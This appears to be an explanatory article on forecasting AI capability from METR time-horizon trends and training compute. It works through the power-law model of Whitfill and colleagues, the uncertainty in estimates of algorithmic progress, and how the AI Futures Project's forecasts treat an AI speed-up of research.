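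The data included three unreleased models that were better than anything the public had seen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, without them, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Two forecasters using the same index and starting date could therefore disagree about whether progress has sped up, depending on whether they include the unreleased models.

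METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research. The public can't properly check this figure because, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence that METR found convincing. METR also wrote that it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If that is right, it is a serious problem for anyone who forecasts capability from compute alone.

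### Converting compute into a time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a simple model for the conversion. They multiply training compute by an algorithmic factor, which measures how much further better methods make each FLOP go. The product is called effective compute, and the time horizon depends on it through a power law:

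time horizon ∝ (algorithmic factor × training compute)^0.454

Ten times as much effective compute therefore makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The algorithmic factor improves when researchers run experiments, and experiments need compute as well. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not the number of researchers, limits this work, and that new ideas may get harder to find. Under these assumptions the algorithmic factor soon settles into growing at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then:

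future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving compute growth means going from 4x a year to 2x. The horizon then takes twice as long to double.

To work one case, suppose that horizons doubled every seven months while a developer's research compute grew 3.3x a year, and that compute growth then falls to 2.5x. (These are Epoch AI's two rates for chip sales, borrowed for the example.) The logarithm of 3.3 is 1.30 times that of 2.5, so the doubling time rises from 7 months to 9.1. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings:

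3.8 × 7 ≈ 26.6 months, or April 2028

3.8 × 9.1 ≈ 34.6 months, or December 2028

The slowdown delays the one-month horizon by eight months. If horizons had been doubling every four months instead of every seven, the one-month horizon would arrive in May 2027 without the slowdown and September 2027 with it, a delay of under five months. The change in doubling time moves the date by 11 months or more, so in this example the past performance trend affects the forecast more than the dispute over compute growth does.

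That dispute may not move the date at all. The calculation assumes that growth actually falls from 3.3x to 2.5x. If compute was growing 2.5x all along, the forecaster has to correct both the past and the future rate, and the two corrections cancel out. A capability forecast of this kind depends on whether compute growth will change, and can be accurate even if the estimate of past growth is quite far off.

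Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI. They estimated its past research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about the chips, their utilisation and their prices. They based its future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI systems reach the one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is longer, seven years, because systems reach that milestone later and so spend more time in the slow period.

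### Does the link between compute and capability hold?

The evidence for the power law is only modest. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line across about four orders of magnitude but levelled off slightly at the top. When they allowed for this levelling off, the delay to a one-week horizon under OpenAI's projections grew from two years to seven. The shape of the curve is therefore the most important input to the compute-based forecast, and it matters more than any plausible dispute about chip sales.

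The model also assumes that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, but Epoch AI finds that horizon growth sped up in 2024. The model rules out AI speeding up research without more compute, which is close to what METR believes is happening at Anthropic. Leaving out human researchers matters less. When the model includes them, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

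A more basic difficulty is that nobody measures algorithmic progress directly. Forecasters infer it by taking the growth in performance and subtracting what compute can explain:

algorithmic growth = horizon growth ÷ 0.454 − compute growth

Suppose effective compute grew 14x a year and training compute grew 4x. Better algorithms must then account for the remaining factor of 3.5. If training compute actually grew 5x, algorithms contributed only 2.8x. An error in the estimated growth of training compute therefore causes an equal and opposite proportional error in estimated algorithmic progress. This matters little if both keep growing as before, but it skews forecasts of what would happen if compute slowed and algorithms didn't.

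Whitfill and colleagues get a central estimate of about 3.5x a year, but their 95% interval, converted from logarithms, runs from 1.9x to 37x. They are reassured by an earlier study's similar result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also reports agreement with earlier work. This agreement would be more persuasive if the studies used separate estimates of training compute, but Whitfill and colleagues take theirs from Epoch AI, as much of the field does.

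Developers also use compute for things other than training the final model, and capability can rise even when the final run shrinks, as it probably did with GPT-5. Whitfill and colleagues deal with this by counting all research compute, including experiments, but that requires knowing how developers divide their chips between research and serving customers. Suppose a company's total compute triples in a year while the share it uses for research falls from 60% to 40%. Its research compute only doubles, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model each doubling of the horizon takes 1.6 times as long as it would if research compute had also tripled. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, but a growing share of that money may go on running models, so their research compute may be growing more slowly.

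Companies may also differ in how much capability they get from the same research compute. Denain and Wu suggest that a developer that is behind can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some of the experiments. Their evidence is mixed. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's.

### How the AI Futures Project combines the two methods

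The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, uses both performance trends and compute. Witkin reports that it has called METR's time-horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the project estimated that the horizon had recently been doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Its model ties the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in compute delays the milestones. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues, the project allows for AI speeding up research and for each doubling of the horizon being easier than the last. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation to produce a range of dates.

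The assumption that doublings get easier can affect a forecast more than anything else. If the horizon doubles every four months, it goes from 12 hours to a working year in about 30 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before (an invented figure), it gets there in 22. Cutting compute growth from 3.3x to 2.5x, with constant doublings, would lengthen the wait to 38 months, so the two assumptions change the time to reach a working year by about the same amount. But if each doubling keeps taking 10% less time, the waiting times add up to only 40 months however many doublings there are, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in the middle of 2029, which no error in counting chips could produce. The performance data can't yet show whether doublings are getting easier, because the models that would test this are the ones METR finds hardest to measure.
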